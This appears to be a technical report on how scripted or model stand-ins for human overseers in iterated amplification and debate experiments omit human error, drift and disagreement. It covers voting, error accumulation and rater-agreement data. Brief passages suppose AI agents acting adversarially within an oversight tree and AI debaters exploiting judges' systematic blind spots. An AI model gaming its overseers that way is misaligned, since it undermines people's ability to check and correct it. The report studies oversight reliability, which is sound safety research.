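# Human Weaknesses That Scripted and Simulated Overseers Leave Out of Amplification Experiments

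## What is iterated amplification, and why do experiments replace the human?

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system to answer questions that are too large for one person to answer or check. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current AI system answer those, and the person combines the results. The AI system then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next, harder question. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe the method and their tests of it at the AI company OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.

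In those tests, a short program did the splitting and combining instead of a person. In later research on related methods, a language model has often taken the human's place. These substitutes are cheaper and more consistent than people, but the method is meant to rely on a very large number of human judgments that feed into one another. It therefore matters which human traits the substitutes leave out, and whether the method could still work with those traits present.

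### How the training works

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well the system is doing. A program can supply this signal for a game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. Christiano and colleagues wanted a signal for tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where no single person can do the work or understand enough of it to judge it.

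H is the human expert, and X is the AI system in training. An overseer is any person, program or model that fills H's role of splitting a question into subquestions and combining the subanswers. In amplification, the overseer answers a question with the help of several copies of X, and the composite system is called Amplifyᴴ(X). Given a question Q, H thinks of a helpful subquestion Q₁, and a copy of X returns an answer A₁. H then asks Q₂, possibly in light of A₁, and so on up to a fixed number k of subquestions, before writing the final answer A.

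X then learns to predict A from Q alone, without splitting Q. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, call this half of the cycle distillation, because it compresses a slow process of many model calls into a single call. They expect some loss, since a single call cannot in general compute everything that many calls can.

At the start, X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone. X first learns to answer questions simple enough for H to handle without help. H can then use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. At each point the composite should be a little better than X alone, so X's training target keeps improving as X does.

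The human supplies the goal as well as skill. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, H has to compare two designs for a public transit system. Copies of X can estimate each design's cost, forecast ridership and look for risks, but somebody must still decide how much risk is acceptable and how to weigh one group of passengers against another. There is no external measure of a good answer. The goal is implicit in how H combines the subanswers, and X is supposed to learn it from that.

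A person could not do this for every training question, so the scheme has one more part, the human predictor H′. This is a second model, which learns to imitate H's decisions and then produces most of the training data in H's place. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records every decision H makes.
2. H′ learns to predict those decisions, that is, which subquestion H asks next and what final answer H gives.
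3. H′, with X's help, answers a much larger number of questions.
4. X learns from the answers that H′ and X produced together.

H′ has an easier task than X because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine subanswers, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to need much less data. It still needs fresh data throughout training, because it must predict how H would react to X's subanswers, which keep changing as X improves. If H′ picks up a habit, good or bad, from H's recorded decisions, that habit will affect most of the data X learns from.

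### From one overseer to a tree of them

Suppose that X learns perfectly at every round. Each answer from X is then the answer H would have given with the help of an earlier X, which in turn answers as H would have with the help of a still earlier one. The result is a tree of questions and subquestions, in which a node is one overseer's handling of one question. If every overseer asks five subquestions and the tree has four levels below the top, it contains 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 nodes, and each further level has five times as many nodes as the one above it. If all goes well, the finished X therefore approximates what Christiano and colleagues call an "exponentially large team of copies of H".

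Training carries out only one level of splitting at a time and relies on X for everything beneath it, so nobody ever assembles the team. The finished X may also reach the same answers through quite different steps from those in the tree.

The idealized version of the tree is called HCH, Paul Christiano's recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a human answers questions by consulting copies of the same human, who can consult further copies, without end. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treats HCH as the limit of this kind of training, which it would reach only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. In his analysis, the scheme's safety therefore depends on whether HCH is safe, which is likely to depend heavily on which humans are in the tree and what policy they follow.

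HCH is a tree of copies of one person, H. A real project would have to collect H's decisions from one person over many months or, more plausibly, from a staff. The idealization does not address what happens to the tree when its nodes are different people, or the same person at different times of day.

### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small algorithmic tasks. In each of them X receives a large structure, which they call the context, and answers questions about it:

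- where an element ends up after a permutation has acted on it many times;
- the value of a variable at the end of a chain of assignments;
- the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern with wildcards;
- the distance between two points in a directed network of 64 points and 128 links;
- the label of the cluster to which a given point belongs.

A hard-coded algorithm played H. It never looked at the whole context, but got the facts it needed by asking primitive questions, such as whether a link ran from one given point to another. These questions went to the context rather than to X, and always returned the correct answer immediately.

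Permutation powering shows the procedure most clearly. A permutation σ of 64 elements sends each element to some element, no two of them to the same one. Write σᵏ(x) for the place where x ends up after k applications of σ. X must learn to give σᵏ(x) for every k from 2 to 63, and the only primitive question is "What is σ(x)?". The script for H rests on the fact that applying the k-th power twice gives the 2k-th power:

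σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To compute σ¹³(x), the script queries X for σ⁶(x) and receives an element y, then queries X for σ⁶(y) and receives z. Because 13 is odd, the script then looks up σ(z) with a primitive question and returns the result. This works only once X can compute sixth powers. The script can compute squares and cubes with primitive questions alone, so X learns these first. Squares and cubes are enough to compute the powers from 4 to 7, which are enough for the powers from 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

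The fully expanded tree for σ¹³(x) has 7 nodes and makes 13 look-ups, the same number as applying σ thirteen times in a row. For the 63rd power, the tree has 31 nodes and makes 63 look-ups. Splitting saves no work by itself, and the gain comes only when X learns to give the answer in one step. Because the splitting rule and the facts at the bottom of the tree are always correct, errors in this task can come only from X and H′.

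For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained models by ordinary supervised learning, directly on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, using about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used none and made between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the script per task. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, with no expectation of beating it.

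This is good evidence that the training loop can be stable, at least with an overseer that makes no mistakes, even though its target keeps moving and nobody supplies the right answers from outside.

### Why a program took the human's place

OpenAI left people out of the experiments because "using an actual human as training signal introduces complications", but it announced in the same post that it planned to use them later. Christiano and colleagues add that algorithmic tasks made the experiments cheap to run and easy to evaluate, because the correct answer to every question is known. The choice was sound experimentally, because if training had failed with a person in the loop, it would have been hard to tell whether the person or the learning procedure was at fault.

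Because the experiments replace the human, they don't show whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could feasibly learn the messy decompositions that would result. The paper lists both limits among its simplifications. Both gaps matter because the method assumes that humans can produce these decompositions and that a model can learn them.

In mid-2019 Evans and colleagues knew of no other paper that had implemented the method. They thought decompositions could come from human experts or from an algorithm, and for high-school mathematics they suggested starting with an algorithm and adding people later. They considered human data the more general option, because outside mathematics there is often no algorithm to write. But they doubted that people's usual ways of solving problems would give the most useful decompositions, so researchers would first have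 to work out what good ones look like and train experts to produce them. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) is more pessimistic, treating human decomposition as hard to scale to complex tasks and proposing to train an AI system to do it instead.

### Four kinds of stand-in

A stand-in is anything that takes the human overseer's place in an experiment. The 2018 script is the simplest kind, and its behaviour is fully known before the experiment starts.

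A learned predictor such as H′ imitates recorded decisions, so how closely it resembles a human depends on who or what made them. In the 2018 experiments, H′ imitated the script and had no human quirks to learn. It could learn such quirks if it were trained on people's decisions. Replacing the human with a model is also part of the method itself. Hubinger notes that the model can take over H's part for a fixed fraction of the questions, or whenever it is confident.

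Other experiments replace the human with a prompted language model, a general-purpose text model instructed to act as the overseer or judge. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a study of question answering about scientific papers, describes decompositions in which a single task can involve hundreds of calls to a language model. Prompted models are also common in research on debate, a related method in which AI systems argue in front of a less capable judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used them as "stand-ins for human judges" to cut costs and iterate faster. Their study covered nine tasks and took about five million model calls, a scale that would be hard to reach with paid judges. They list studies with human judges as future work. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026)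 also used weaker models as judges, and they point out that human labels remain expensive and usually arrive too late to keep pace with training.

The justification for replacing the human is often thin. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, observes that researchers who replace human ratings with a model's typically report only how often the two agree. An agreement rate is useful, but it does not show whether the model and the people make mistakes on the same questions, or whether the people would have given the same ratings a week later.

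Finally, researchers can make a prompted model less uniform by adding random noise or by using several personas that judge differently. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for training on human feedback, does both, using 13 simulated annotators and corrupting some of their labels at random. This report later discusses evidence on whether such additions change an experiment's outcome.

### What a script guarantees

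The script has certain properties simply because somebody wrote it that way. The table sets the corresponding human property beside each.

| Scripted overseer, by construction | Human overseer |
|---|---|
| Gives the same answer each time it meets the same question | May answer differently on a second occasion, or differently from a colleague |
| Does not drift: the last question gets the same treatment as the first | May tire, lose attention, or shift standards over an hour or a year |
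| Applies one set of criteria throughout | Holds values that other careful overseers may not share |
| Costs next to nothing to run again | Needs time and pay for every answer |

The first row needs a small qualification because the script makes some random choices in the shortest-path task, such as whether to ask X for the next step or try a random neighbour. However, the script fixes the odds of these choices, so they are the same on every run.

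The other stand-ins differ from the table in some ways. A prompted model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the 13 annotators in *AlpacaFarm* do not all apply the same criteria. But none of these stand-ins gets tired over an afternoon, and all of them are cheap compared with a person.

The third row is easy to overlook because Christiano and colleagues seem to have dealt with it. They say copies of X have an advantage over human organizations because they come with no incentives, politics or conflicting preferences to manage. That is a fair point about X, but if forty people share the work of H, their conflicting preferences are in the records from which H′ learns, and X will be trained on however H′ combines them.

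## How reliable must each overseer be in a tree of many?

The scripted overseer of 2018 never made a mistake, so its trees could grow to any size without losing accuracy. Human mistakes add up across a tree, so an error rate that would be excellent for a single worker can make the whole tree's answer wrong.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose that each node errs with probability ε, independently of the others, and that a single error anywhere spoils the final answer. One node is right with probability 1 − ε, two nodes are both right with probability (1 − ε)², and for a tree of N nodes:

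P(success) = (1 − ε)ᴺ

A tree with seven levels, in which every overseer above the bottom row asks two subquestions, has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 nodes. If each overseer's error rate ε is 1%, the tree succeeds with probability 0.99¹²⁷, or about 28%. For the tree to succeed 90% of the time, each overseer would have to err on no more than about one question in 1,200.

The usual remedy is to have several overseers answer the same question and combine their answers. With three overseers and a majority vote, a node fails only if at least two of them err. The probability of this is 3ε²(1 − ε) for exactly two errors plus ε³ for three, or 3ε² − 2ε³ in total. For ε = 1% that is about 0.03%, and the 127-node tree succeeds about 96% of the time. This requires 381 human judgments instead of 127.

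The same arithmetic gives the figures below. The larger tree is the one with five subquestions per overseer and four levels below the top.

| Nodes | Error per judgment | One overseer per node | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 1% | 28% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 127 | 5% | 0.1% | 40% | 86% |
| 781 | 1% | 0.04% | 79% | 99% |
| 781 | 5% | practically 0 | 0.3% | 40% |

Voting is very effective at an error rate of 1% but much less effective at 5%, where the larger tree is wrong more often than right even with panels of five.

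All of this assumes that one error makes the final answer wrong. That is almost exactly true for permutation powering in the 2018 experiments, because no two elements share a destination, so a wrong element stays wrong through every later step unless a second error undoes the first. The assumption is too pessimistic for many other questions. An overseer comparing two transit designs may get one bad ridership forecast and still choose the better design, or may notice that the forecast looks odd and ask again.

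A small extension of the formula shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that an error in a subanswer also spoils the answer above it. In the 127-node tree, the expected number of errors that reach the top is then

ε × (1 + 2q + (2q)² + … + (2q)⁶)

With q = 1 this sum is 127ε, as before. With q = ½ it is only 7ε, and the tree succeeds about 93% of the time without voting. Below ½ the sum stays bounded however many levels the tree has, so the tree's size hardly matters. With five subquestions per overseer, the threshold for q is ⅕. A tree can therefore tolerate ordinary human error only if overseers catch enough of the bad subanswers they receive.

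### Reliability amplification

Christiano described this problem in 2016, two years before the experiments, though he was concerned with worse failures than an occasional wrong fact. In his model, an agent acts in good faith with probability 1 − ε and as an adversary with probability ε. Amplification makes failure more likely because the combined system relies on many agents. If it consults ten, and each acts as an adversary 1% of the time, at least one does so almost 10% of the time. Each further round of amplification raises the risk, until failure is close to certain.

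His proposed counter-measure, reliability amplification, adds a vote:

1. Draw three agents from the current system and let them discuss the question for a while.
2. Have each of them propose an action.
3. Have each of them vote for every proposal it approves of.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If all three agents are good, so is the result. The probability that two or more are bad is about 3ε², which is small enough to ignore. That leaves the case of one bad agent, which has a probability of about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would then select the bad one a third of the time, giving a failure rate of 3ε × ⅓ = ε, the same as with no vote. Voting helps only if the two good agents recognise good proposals more often than chance. If the bad proposal wins only one time in ten, the failure rate falls to 0.3ε, and repeating the procedure lowers it further.

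Voting becomes harder when agents must make a sequence of choices, as overseers do. An overseer asks a first subquestion with some plan for the second and third. If three overseers propose different first subquestions, the vote picks one and commits the group to one overseer's plan. If that overseer fails at the next step, the other two cannot take over because they do not know the rest of the plan. Christiano concluded that the agents must first be able to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue.

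Amplification makes the system more capable but less reliable, while voting makes it more reliable but somewhat less capable. Christiano asked whether a project could alternate them and gain on both counts. In the best case, voting turns an error rate of ε into roughly 3ε². If each amplified answer then relies on ten such votes, a full cycle turns ε into about 30ε², which is an improvement only if ε is below 1/30, or about 3.3%. An initial error rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one cycle and 0.03% after two, whereas a rate of 5% rises to about 7% after one cycle and keeps climbing.

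Christiano thought it more likely that voting would only divide the error rate by some constant factor R, at a cost of Δ in capability. If amplification multiplies the error rate by R′ and adds Δ′ in capability, the combination makes progress when

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, suppose amplification multiplies errors by ten and adds three units of capability, while each round of voting divides errors by three and removes one unit of capability. Returning errors to their original level takes about 2.1 rounds of voting, which leaves a net gain of 0.9 units. If each round removed two units instead, the system would lose more capability than it gained. Christiano considered the condition quite plausible but far from certain. He also noted that the reliability of the human and of the learning procedure limits how far errors can fall.

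Ordinary redundant computing, in which three machines run the same program and the majority output is accepted, avoids most of these worries. Christiano gave three reasons why agents are a harder case. First, correct machines produce identical output, but good agents may give different good answers and split their votes. In his example of 99 good answers and one bad one, agents who cannot agree at all never improve on the original error rate. Second, ordinary redundancy ignores differences in ability, but an adversary much cleverer than its two colleagues could sway the discussion, or steer them toward whichever of their own proposals has a flaw they cannot see. Third, debating and criticising proposals takes time away from each agent's own thinking about the question.

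### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures from 1952 published in 1956, John von Neumann asked how a machine could compute reliably if every component sometimes misfires. His opening example is a memory cell that holds one bit by passing it on at each step. If each step flips the bit with probability ε, the chance that the bit is still correct after s steps is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ. At ε = 1%, this is about 57% after a hundred steps. In the long run, the cell's contents have no connection with the bit originally stored, and von Neumann considered this a greater danger than plain wrong answers.

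His remedy was a component that takes three inputs and outputs the majority. The component is itself unreliable, which separates his analysis from the simple vote above. Let each input be wrong with probability η, independently, and let the component misfire with probability ε. The majority of the inputs is wrong with probability Θ = 3η² − 2η³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the component works, or if the majority is right and the component misfires:

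η′ = (1 − ε)Θ + ε(1 − Θ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

When the outputs are fed through layer after layer of the same kind, the error rate settles slightly above ε, provided ε is below 1/6, or about 17%. For example, if components misfire 8% of the time, the error rate settles at about 10%. If ε is 1/6 or more, each layer adds more noise than it removes. With ε at 20%, inputs that are wrong 20% of the time give outputs that are wrong 26% of the time after one layer, 30% after two and 33% after three, and the error rate keeps rising toward 50%, the same as a coin toss.

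Other designs can raise this threshold, though not by much. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) presents a bound by William Evans and Leonard Schulman, under which no arrangement of three-input components can compute reliably at scale if each component errs more than about 21% of the time. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) gives Evans and Schulman's exact threshold for formulas, which are tree-shaped circuits, when each component has an odd number of inputs. This works out to 1/6 (about 17%) for three inputs, about 23% for five and about 27% for seven.

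These thresholds mark where reliability becomes impossible, and a working machine needs components much more reliable than that. Voting on copies of an answer only preserves it. A step that computes something new combines several inputs, any of which may be wrong, so it can raise the error rate from η to as much as ε + 3η, where ε is the rate at which a component misfires. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing steps with voting steps, a pattern that *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) identifies as the hallmark of his construction. The construction required ε to be below 0.73%, and a final error rate of 2% required an ε of only 0.41%. It also roughly tripled the number of components with each additional step. A calculation 160 steps deep would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, which von Neumann put somewhat above the supposed number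 of electrons in the universe.

An amplification tree alternates in the same way if overseers combine subanswers and panels then vote on the results. The 96% success rate for the 127-node tree assumed that the votes were counted without error. A program can count them if overseers choose from a fixed list of options. If overseers write their answers in sentences, somebody has to read the three answers, decide whether they agree, and settle on one. If this person also errs 1% of the time, each node has an error rate of about 1.03%. The tree then succeeds about 27% of the time, slightly less than the 28% it achieved without voting, even though it uses four times as many human judgments.

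Von Neumann met the same obstacle. If a single last component delivers a machine's result, the machine cannot be more reliable than that component. He avoided this limit by never reducing the answer to one signal. A bundle of N lines carries each message, and the machine reads "yes" if at least 93% of the lines are active and "no" if at most 7% are. This requires ε below 1.07% and very large bundles. In one of his examples, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that misfire 0.5% of the time needs bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* reports that von Neumann was unhappy with this result because it required better neurons than he could expect to find in real brains.

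The human equivalent of a bundle is a panel of overseers who each pass their own answer up the tree, with no chairperson to merge the answers. This is feasible for yes-or-no answers, the only kind von Neumann analysed, but much harder to picture when each answer is a paragraph about transit policy.

He also thought it "unrealistic" to treat ε as constant and each misfire as independent of the rest, although this was his central assumption. A real component may fail more often on some inputs than on others, its error rate may depend on its recent history or change with time and surroundings, and two components of the same type may differ. He left that more complicated problem unsolved. These complications describe people at work at least as well as they describe neurons.

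### Human judgment as a random oracle

More recent theory builds human inconsistency into the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyses debates between two AI systems before a human judge. The goal is to use only a few human judgments to settle questions that would otherwise take a very large number. In the paper's model, a written plan is a program that can call an oracle, a black box that represents human judgment and answers yes or no. The oracle's answers are random. For each question z, it says yes with some fixed probability, and each response is independent of every other.

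One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Under the plan, system A must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, as judged by humans. For a given study, A states the probability that a human would see such a flaw, for instance ¾. System B can accept this estimate or challenge it. If B challenges it, a number of human raters judge the study, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to ¾. Disagreement among raters therefore does no harm in this model, because the correct answer is the share of raters who say yes.

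The difficulty is that small inaccuracies add up. If a plan has T steps and A misstates each probability by an amount of the order of 1/T, no single misstatement is large enough for a modest sample of raters to detect, yet together they can reverse the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude this with a stability requirement called a Lipschitz condition. Let O be the true oracle and O′ any other. A plan is K-Lipschitz if, for every input,

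|P(yes with O) − P(yes with O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any one question)

K measures how strongly the plan magnifies small changes in judgment. In the 127-node tree where every error is fatal, raising each overseer's error rate from 0 to 1% cuts the success rate from 100% to 28%, so K is at least 72. A plan that follows the majority of many judgments, each with a 90% chance of yes, is far more stable. Its conclusion hardly changes until that chance falls to nearly 50%, so a K of about 2.5 is enough.

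Their theorem states that the number of human judgments a debate needs grows with K² and does not depend on the length of the plan. The saving disappears once K reaches about the square root of T, the number of steps. For 127 steps, that limit is about 11, and the fragile tree's K is well above it. In effect, the condition requires plans whose conclusion does not depend on every judgment being right.

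The result concerns rates of growth, and its constants are very large. In the written protocol, a challenge with K = 1 requires around 20 million samples of human judgment on the contested step. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and practical debates would presumably use much smaller samples and accept weaker guarantees.

A more serious limit is that the oracle's probabilities define what is correct. If most raters miss a certain kind of flaw, A wins by predicting that they will miss it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible in many ways, and they leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that is wrong on some questions. In their conference slides on the same work, they list bias in human judgments under future work and warn that debaters may exploit questions that judges systematically get wrong.

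### A million steps without an error

A recent experiment shows how well voting can work when the nodes take little compute and are easy to repeat. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A language model that errs on 1% of moves would, on average, make its first error after about a hundred.

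MAKER makes every move a separate task. A fresh call to the model receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the position that results. The system repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. If each vote is correct with probability p and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the correct answer wins with probability

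1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

A small increase in k, the required lead in votes, greatly improves the chance of finishing without an error. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of two at every move would give about a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so a task a thousand times longer needs a few more votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model, with a lead of three, and it completed every move correctly.

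The mathematics assumes that errors are independent, and the experiment tested this assumption. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two separate runs never failed on the same move. The full run was a hundred times longer and showed some clustering of errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most, but this happened much more often when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, against about 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER therefore discarded long or badly formatted answers and asked again, which removed some of the clustering, though one move still took 18 rounds.

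The result supports von Neumann's principle on a much larger scale than he could test, but it depends heavily on the choice of task. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Every move had exactly one right answer, so a program could count votes by checking for identical text. Because the right answers were known, the researchers could measure the error rate in advance and set k accordingly. Amplification assigns the human overseer open-ended steps, such as deciding how to split a problem, which the researchers leave to future work. In those steps, answers may not match exactly and some uncertainty may be impossible to remove.

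Collecting repeated votes would also be far less convenient with people. Each call to the model starts with no memory of the last one, so the same model can vote on a question many times. A person who sees a question again may remember their earlier answer, so a panel of three generally needs three people, each with their own habits and values. MAKER used a little over three million votes on a puzzle that a few lines of code can solve. At ten seconds per vote, that would take about 8,700 hours of human work.

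### Five reliability conditions

These arguments require human overseers to meet five reliability conditions, which no single source lists together. Each condition belongs to a particular step.

1. *Low error on every question.* Majority voting needs this, because it helps only on questions that the individual overseer usually gets right. A low average is not enough if it hides a few questions on which most overseers fail. If people also do the combining, their error rate must be well under von Neumann's threshold.
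2. *Independent errors.* The fall from ε to about 3ε² comes from multiplying the probabilities of separate mistakes, which is valid only if one overseer's mistake does not make the same mistake by another more likely. Random errors meet this condition and shared errors do not.
3. *An answer that sound overseers can agree on.* Counting votes requires it. Good overseers who each give a different good answer produce no majority, and someone fallible must then choose among them.
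4. *Judgment that is stable over time.* Setting the size of a panel depends on an error rate that somebody measured earlier, and the random oracle has a fixed probability for each question. If overseers change during the work, the measurement no longer describes them, and two parts of one tree may rest on different standards.
5. *Repetition that is affordable.* Redundancy multiplies the number of judgments by three, five or more at every node, and measuring the error rate in the first place takes further judgments.

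## How often do people contradict each other and themselves?

The error rates in the calculations above, 1% and 5% per judgment, were chosen for convenience and not measured on people. The nearest evidence comes from preference labelling, in which paid raters compare or score answers from AI systems and developers train models on the results. Choosing the better of two answers resembles an overseer's last step, settling on a final answer. Raters don't split questions, however, so preference labelling gives no error rate for splitting.

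Inter-rater disagreement occurs when two raters answer the same question differently. Intra-rater inconsistency occurs when one rater answers the same question differently on two occasions. Either can occur without the other. For example, a strict examiner and a lenient one may disagree about every essay, even if each would give the same marks on a second reading.

### How researchers measure agreement

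The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It looks better than it should when there are few options, because two people choosing between A and B by tossing coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two raters agree on 70% of items and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.4. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters.

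Correcting for chance agreement can mislead when nearly all answers are the same. In one check in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems use remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, exactly the rate expected by chance, so kappa was 0. This does not mean the annotators were unreliable, because the sample had too few bad items to show whether they could both recognise one. Studies that measure how well overseers catch rare errors face the same problem.

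Researchers measure intra-rater consistency with a test-retest design. The same person judges the same items again after a delay, without seeing their earlier answers, and the researchers count how many answers match.

Agreement rates can also be converted into rough error rates. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that two raters each err with probability ε, independently. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

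P(agree) = (1 − ε)² + ε²

An error rate of 1% would give 98% agreement, and 5% would give about 90%. Agreement of 80% implies an error rate of about 11%, and 70% implies about 18%. These implied error rates are too high if some questions have two equally good answers, and too low if raters make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

### Agreement between raters

Raters and Anthropic researchers agreed 63% of the time on comparisons in a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 new participants to judge comparisons from the same dataset, and they matched the existing labels only 56% of the time. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports 70% agreement between trained experts and members of the public on 209 items. The two groups gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5% of the items, so most disagreements were milder.

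More recent figures fall in a similar range. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three raters were unanimous on 51% of 150 pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two raters agreed about 68% of the time on average. Their alpha was 0.35, and kappa for individual pairs of raters ranged from 0.12 to 0.63. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators choosing among four labels were unanimous on 39% of items. After accounting for chance, they agreed slightly more than the *PADMÉ* raters, because random guessing would produce unanimity 6% of the time with four labels and 25% with two.

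The tasks differ too much for these numbers to show a trend. But none of them is close to the 98% agreement that a 1% error rate would produce.

Language models agree with one another much more than people do. In *TaP*, models that labelled the same comparisons agreed more than 90% of the time, so an experiment with prompted models as overseers probably starts with less disagreement than one with human overseers. Checking the models against people may not reveal this difference. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five human judges were unanimous on about a quarter of the items, and a model judge did best where the humans agreed most. A high match rate on those items is weak evidence that the model would match people on contested ones.

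### The same rater three days later

Test-retest figures are rarer because they require people to come back. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether users like AI answers that draw on stored personal information, includes a small test of this kind. Ten participants returned after three days and again judged 75 pairs of answers to questions from their own chat histories. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 cases, or 68%. They chose the same answer again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

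With only 75 repeats, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 57% to 78%. A second verdict of "about the same" also counted as a change, so not every mismatch was a reversal. If every mismatch had been a reversal, the formula above would give an error rate of 20% per judgment. A vote of five people with that error rate would still be wrong about 6% of the time, and getting below 1% would take 13 people.

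People in this test agreed with themselves about as often as raters in the other studies agreed with each other, although the comparison is loose because the tasks differ. If two raters hold the same views but each wavers at random, they will disagree with each other as often as each disagrees with their own earlier answers. Only disagreement beyond that level is evidence of a lasting difference between them, such as a difference in values.

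Asking people to explain a recorded decision is a weak way to check it. In Wu's experiment, participants chose the better of two AI answers and then justified their choice on a separate page. Four times per participant, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and many wrote reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. Because the page showed only one answer, they had to rely on memory to notice a swap, much as an overseer reviewing an old log of decisions would.

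### Conflicting ratings in two public datasets

In *Position*, the most detailed study of self-contradiction in this kind of data, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings do not reflect any settled preference. They draw on older survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

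Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases in which one person had rated two very similar items. PRISM contains scores that people gave to AI responses in conversation. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by 15 points or more. By this standard, 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

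Some people contradicted themselves widely. One person scored the same reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0.

Both headline percentages need careful interpretation. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical AI responses. In the other 71, the person may have given different scores because the responses differed. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. In a robustness check on a much larger pool, at the same level of similarity, 55% of pairs conflicted.

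The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent and four to differ in ways that should affect the score, for example because one prompt asked for more graphic detail. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the more harmful prompt at least 15 points higher, which the paper's later analysis treats as the right response. Leaving those out reduces the rate to about 20%. Li and colleagues also chose mostly borderline prompts for the dataset, so ordinary work would probably produce fewer conflicts.

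For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They sorted these cases by likely cause:

- 25 were non-attitudes, where the rater had no real view to express. The "Hello" exchange is one of these.
- 14 were constructed preferences, which a rater puts together on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.
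- 4 were measurement artifacts, such as a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt. The same rater gave it 1 on another occasion.
- 1 was a genuine but unsettled opinion on a political question.

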